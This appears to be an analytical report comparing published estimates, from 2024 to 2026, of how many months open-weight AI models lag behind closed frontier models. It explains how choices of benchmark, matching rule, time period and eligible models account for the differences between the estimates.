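Estimates published from 2024 to 2026 range from about three months to about a year. Many of them are compatible, and differ because researchers chose different periods, rules, tests and models. The table lists the main estimates in order of publication. "To release" means the lag ends on the day the open-weight model came out, and "to date" means it ends on a chosen later day.

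| Estimate | Period | Dates used | Matching rule | Tests | Eligible followers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, November 2024 | 2018–2024 | To release | Same score on one test | Several, taken separately | Any open model | About 12 (5 to 22 by task) |
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | 2023–2025 | Distance between trend lines | Same score on the trend | Four measures, taken separately | Open models that fit on one gaming card | 6 to 12 |
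| Epoch AI, October 2025 | January 2023–October 2025 | To release | Statistical tie | ECI | Any open-weight model | 3.5 |
| Lambert, February 2026 | Early 2026 | Not stated | Expert judgement | No single test | Any open-weight model | About 6 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | April 2026 | To release | Similar overall score | Public and unpublished | Chinese models | 8 |
| Study of 17 benchmarks, May 2026 | Early 2026 | To release | First to cross each threshold | 9 public, 8 private | Any open-weight model | 4 to 6 public, 8 to 10 private |
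| Epoch AI, May 2026 | January–May 2026 | To date, averaged over 148 days | Statistical tie | ECI | Any open-weight model | 4 (6 with a strict match) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | June 2026 | To release | Similar overall score | Public and unpublished | Chinese models | 6 |
| AISI, July 2026 | April–June 2026 | To release | Similar performance | Hacking | Two leading open-weight models | 4 to 7 |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | November 2025–April 2026 | To release | Same average score | Agentic tasks | Any open-weight model | 4.8 |
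| Mozilla, 2026 | 2026 | Calculated from growth rates | Ratio of task lengths | METR's time horizons | Any open-weight model | 4.4 |
| Barry, October 2026 | October 2026 | To date | Same index score | Hacking | Any open-weight model | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | December 3, 2026 | To date | Same or higher score | Progress Index | Any open-weight model; American only | 3.1; 5.8 |

Few rows differ in only one column, so the difference between two results rarely isolates the effect of a single choice. The best evidence comes from researchers who calculated a lag twice and changed only one choice.

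### Four months, six months and ten

The tie rule fully explains the difference between four and six months, because Epoch AI changed nothing else between the two calculations.

Epoch AI estimates a lag of four months and Raschka estimates three, but Raschka counts a match only when the open-weight model reaches the closed model's score. The comparable Epoch AI figure is six months, so the two estimates differ by about three months. They also use different indexes and cover different parts of 2026, and one is an average while the other describes a single day. Nobody has published the calculations that would show how much each difference contributes.

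A single study used one method to estimate a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Dates, matching rule and eligible models therefore can't explain the difference. But the private benchmarks differ from the public ones in other ways besides secrecy, so we don't know how much of the four-month difference is due to secrecy.

These two choices explain nearly all of the difference between the four-month and ten-month estimates. Requiring a strict match instead of a tie raises Epoch AI's estimate from four months to six, the top of the range for public tests. Switching to private tests then raises it to about ten. This sum is rough because Epoch AI averages over days, while the other study averages over the gaps that each new model closes.

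The choice of test can also change the estimate a lot, even for the same open-weight model and end date. At its release in June 2026, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index. It was about four months behind on CAISI's hacking benchmarks and AISI's short hacking tasks, six on CAISI's overall suite, and almost seven on AISI's long attack. That spread is about half as wide as the range from three to ten months. Some of the spread may come from the matching rules, since both institutes looked for similar performance rather than an equal score.

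### A year in 2024, three months in 2025

Epoch AI estimated the lag at about a year in November 2024 and about three months in October 2025. Most of the difference may come from the two estimates measuring different things, rather than from open-weight developers catching up fast.

Llama 3.1 405B, the best-known example in the 2024 study, took 16 months to match GPT-4. Epoch AI's 2025 method instead compares each open-weight model with the closed frontier at that model's own capability level, where Llama tied with the best closed model of the day. The same release therefore supports a lag of 16 months for GPT-4's capability and a time gap of zero in July 2024.

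The periods also overlap. The 2025 average starts in January 2023, so almost two of its three years fall before the earlier study came out. It includes the 14 months that open-weight developers took to match GPT-4. A fair test of whether the lag has fallen would compare separate periods.

Epoch AI also replaced separate tests with an index and began counting ties as matches. No published calculation applies the 2024 method to 2025 models, so we can't tell how much of the eight- or nine-month difference between the two estimates comes from real progress and how much from changes in method.

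### Which models are eligible?

Restricting the followers to one country can lengthen the lag or leave it unchanged. On Raschka's index, counting only American open-weight models raises the lag on December 3 from 93 to 177 days. The index, date and rule are the same, so the restriction accounts for all 84 extra days. Counting only Chinese models would leave the lag at 93 days, because the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is already Chinese.

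Because the leading open-weight models are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American, people often treat the open-versus-closed lag and the China-versus-US lag as the same. For example, the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* presents Mozilla's estimate as a lag between the two countries.

China's lag behind the United States differs from the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones when a Chinese company keeps its best model closed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives March 2026 scores from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. The best Chinese model, the closed Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464, and the best open-weight model, GLM-5, scored 1,454. China's lag was therefore slightly shorter than the open-weight lag.

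A much tighter restriction is to count only models that people can run at home. For its August 2025 estimate of the lag for models that fit on a single gaming card, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the record scores of these small models and another to those of the overall frontier, then averaged the distance between the lines:

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
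| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 7.4 months |
| Chatbot Arena (people's votes) | 12.4 months |

The Arena figure is more accurate for the period as a whole than for its end. Small models on Arena were gaining 125 points a year, compared with 80 for the frontier, so the lag was shrinking. In July 2025 the best small model, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B, scored 1,382. A closed model had passed that level less than eight months earlier.

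The estimate also depends on how people use the card. Epoch AI assumed that developers compress each parameter to about half a byte and that a user needs room for 8,000 tokens of text. Under these assumptions, a card with 32 gigabytes of memory holds a model of about 40 billion parameters. But reasoning models can write answers of 20,000 tokens, which take more than twice as much working memory and, by Epoch AI's formula, lower the limit to about 25 billion parameters.

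Allowing for longer answers lowers the limit and adds about two months to the estimated lag. The lower limit excludes Qwen3 30B-A3B, which scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index 180 days after a closed model had reached that level. The best remaining model in Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, scored 49 and was 243 days behind.

Epoch AI's estimate of the lag for open-weight models of any size is 3.5 months, while the estimate for models small enough to run at home is 6 to 12 months. The difference between them doesn't isolate the effect of hardware, because the two estimates use different tests and only the 3.5-month estimate counts ties as matches. Having to run a model at home probably adds some months to the lag, but the number can't be worked out from these figures.

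### What a score gap hides

Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index reported that the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model on Chatbot Arena fell from 8.04 percent in January 2024 to 1.70 percent in February 2025. The 2026 edition puts the lead at 0.5 percent in August 2024 and 3.4 percent in March 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and GLM-5 scored 1,454. A reader could easily take the 3.4 percent gap to mean that open-weight models have almost caught up.

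Percentages mean little on this scale because its zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would cut the lead from 3.4 to 2.0 percent without changing how often each model wins. The difference in points is more informative, because a 49-point lead means people prefer the closed model's answer about 57 percent of the time.

Converting a gap in points into months requires knowing how fast the closed frontier improves. In the 2026 edition, the best score rose from 1,322 in spring 2023 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 64 points a year. Epoch AI's figure for the period up to August 2025 is 80 points a year. At those rates, a 49-point gap equals a lag of seven to nine months, about twice Epoch AI's average for early 2026.

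The same conversion reconciles two claims about China that seem to conflict. Stanford HAI writes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", based on a 39-point lead, or 2.7 percent. At 64 to 80 points a year, 39 points is six to seven months. That spring, CAISI used very different tests and put China a similar distance behind, at eight months.

On a test where progress is fast, a similar lag in months produces a large gap in scores. Epoch AI tests how well models reason about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. In September 2026, it reported that scores had risen from 28 to 80 percent in ten months and that open-weight models were about seven months behind. If scores rose steadily, seven months corresponds to about 36 percentage points.

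### Mollick and Naam

In June 2026, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, put the lag at 8 to 12 months in coding, while the technology writer Ramez Naam put it at four months overall.

Both could be right, because they answered different questions. Suppose the overall lag is a simple average of the lags in five fields. If coding is ten months behind and the other four fields average 2.5 months, the overall lag is only four months. Real indexes combine scores rather than lags, but they can hide a weak field in the same way. Lambert objects to averaged scores partly for this reason, and argues against averaging when presenting results for Olmo, the open models Lambert helps build at the research institute Ai2.

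The estimates disagree even about coding alone. Dborin, using Artificial Analysis data, put the coding lag at one or two months in mid-2026. Lambert also expects open models to stay close behind in coding, because public code is plentiful and computers can check whether a program works. Mollick's figure suggests the opposite.

Unpublished tests give Mollick some support. In April 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent on CAISI's PortBench software test. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, scored 60. DeepSeek was therefore more than two months behind on this test, but CAISI's published results don't include enough older closed models to determine how much more. The disagreement about coding may depend on whether "coding" means passing well-known tests or handling unfamiliar work.

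### Has the lag shrunk, held or grown?

The best evidence that the lag has shrunk comes from AISI, which estimated the lag for hacking at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and at 4 to 7 months in July 2026. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also finds, using other organisations' data, that the general performance gap narrowed over two years to between 4 and 8 months. Cloutier and colleagues report a steeper fall, from 17 months to 4.8, but their result depends heavily on which models they chose for each period.

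Some evidence suggests that the lag has grown. In the study of 17 benchmarks, it has risen since January 2025 on both public and private tests. The AI Index shows a similar pattern, with a low point in August 2024. Mantell and Stewart describe Epoch AI's gap as "widening slightly" between October 2025 and May 2026, although the increase is within the margin of uncertainty.

In February 2026, Lambert wrote that a gap of about six months was "holding steady", and considered a future lag of six to nine months by far the most likely outcome. Lambert argues that open-weight developers keep improving, but closed developers have a better sense of which abilities matter and keep adding new ones. Lambert is a self-described advocate of open models, so this view does not favour Lambert's own side. However, the six-month figure is a judgement, and Lambert gives no rule for recalculating it. Dborin's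 average over 18 measures, flat at just under five months, independently supports the view that the gap is steady.

Using a single index and a single rule removes some of the confusion. With a strict match, Epoch AI's 2026 scores give these lags for leading open-weight models on the day they came out:

| Open-weight model | Release | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 33 days |
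| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 105 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 34 days |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 162 days |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | At least 100 days |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 229 days |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 173 days |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 153 days |

Whether the lag is rising or falling depends mainly on where the trend starts. In January 2024, before the first row of the table, no open-weight model had tied with GPT-4, which was already more than nine months old. The lag falls if the trend starts then, rises if it starts with Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek-R1, and falls if it starts with DeepSeek-V3.2. The average lag for the five releases from May 2025 onward is at least 163 days, or 5.4 months, which is close to Lambert's six months.

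The lag was therefore probably shorter in early 2026 than at the start of 2024, but longer than at the low points in July 2024 and January 2025. The rise after January 2025 is less certain than it looks in the table, because Epoch AI's averages, which count ties as matches, barely rose.

Evidence from after April 2026 points to a steady or slightly shorter lag. CAISI's figure fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, and Raschka's figure for the lag at release fell by a month between Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI saw little change in the hacking lag by December. These results come from different tests, so they can't be added to the table, and each comparison rests on only two or three models.
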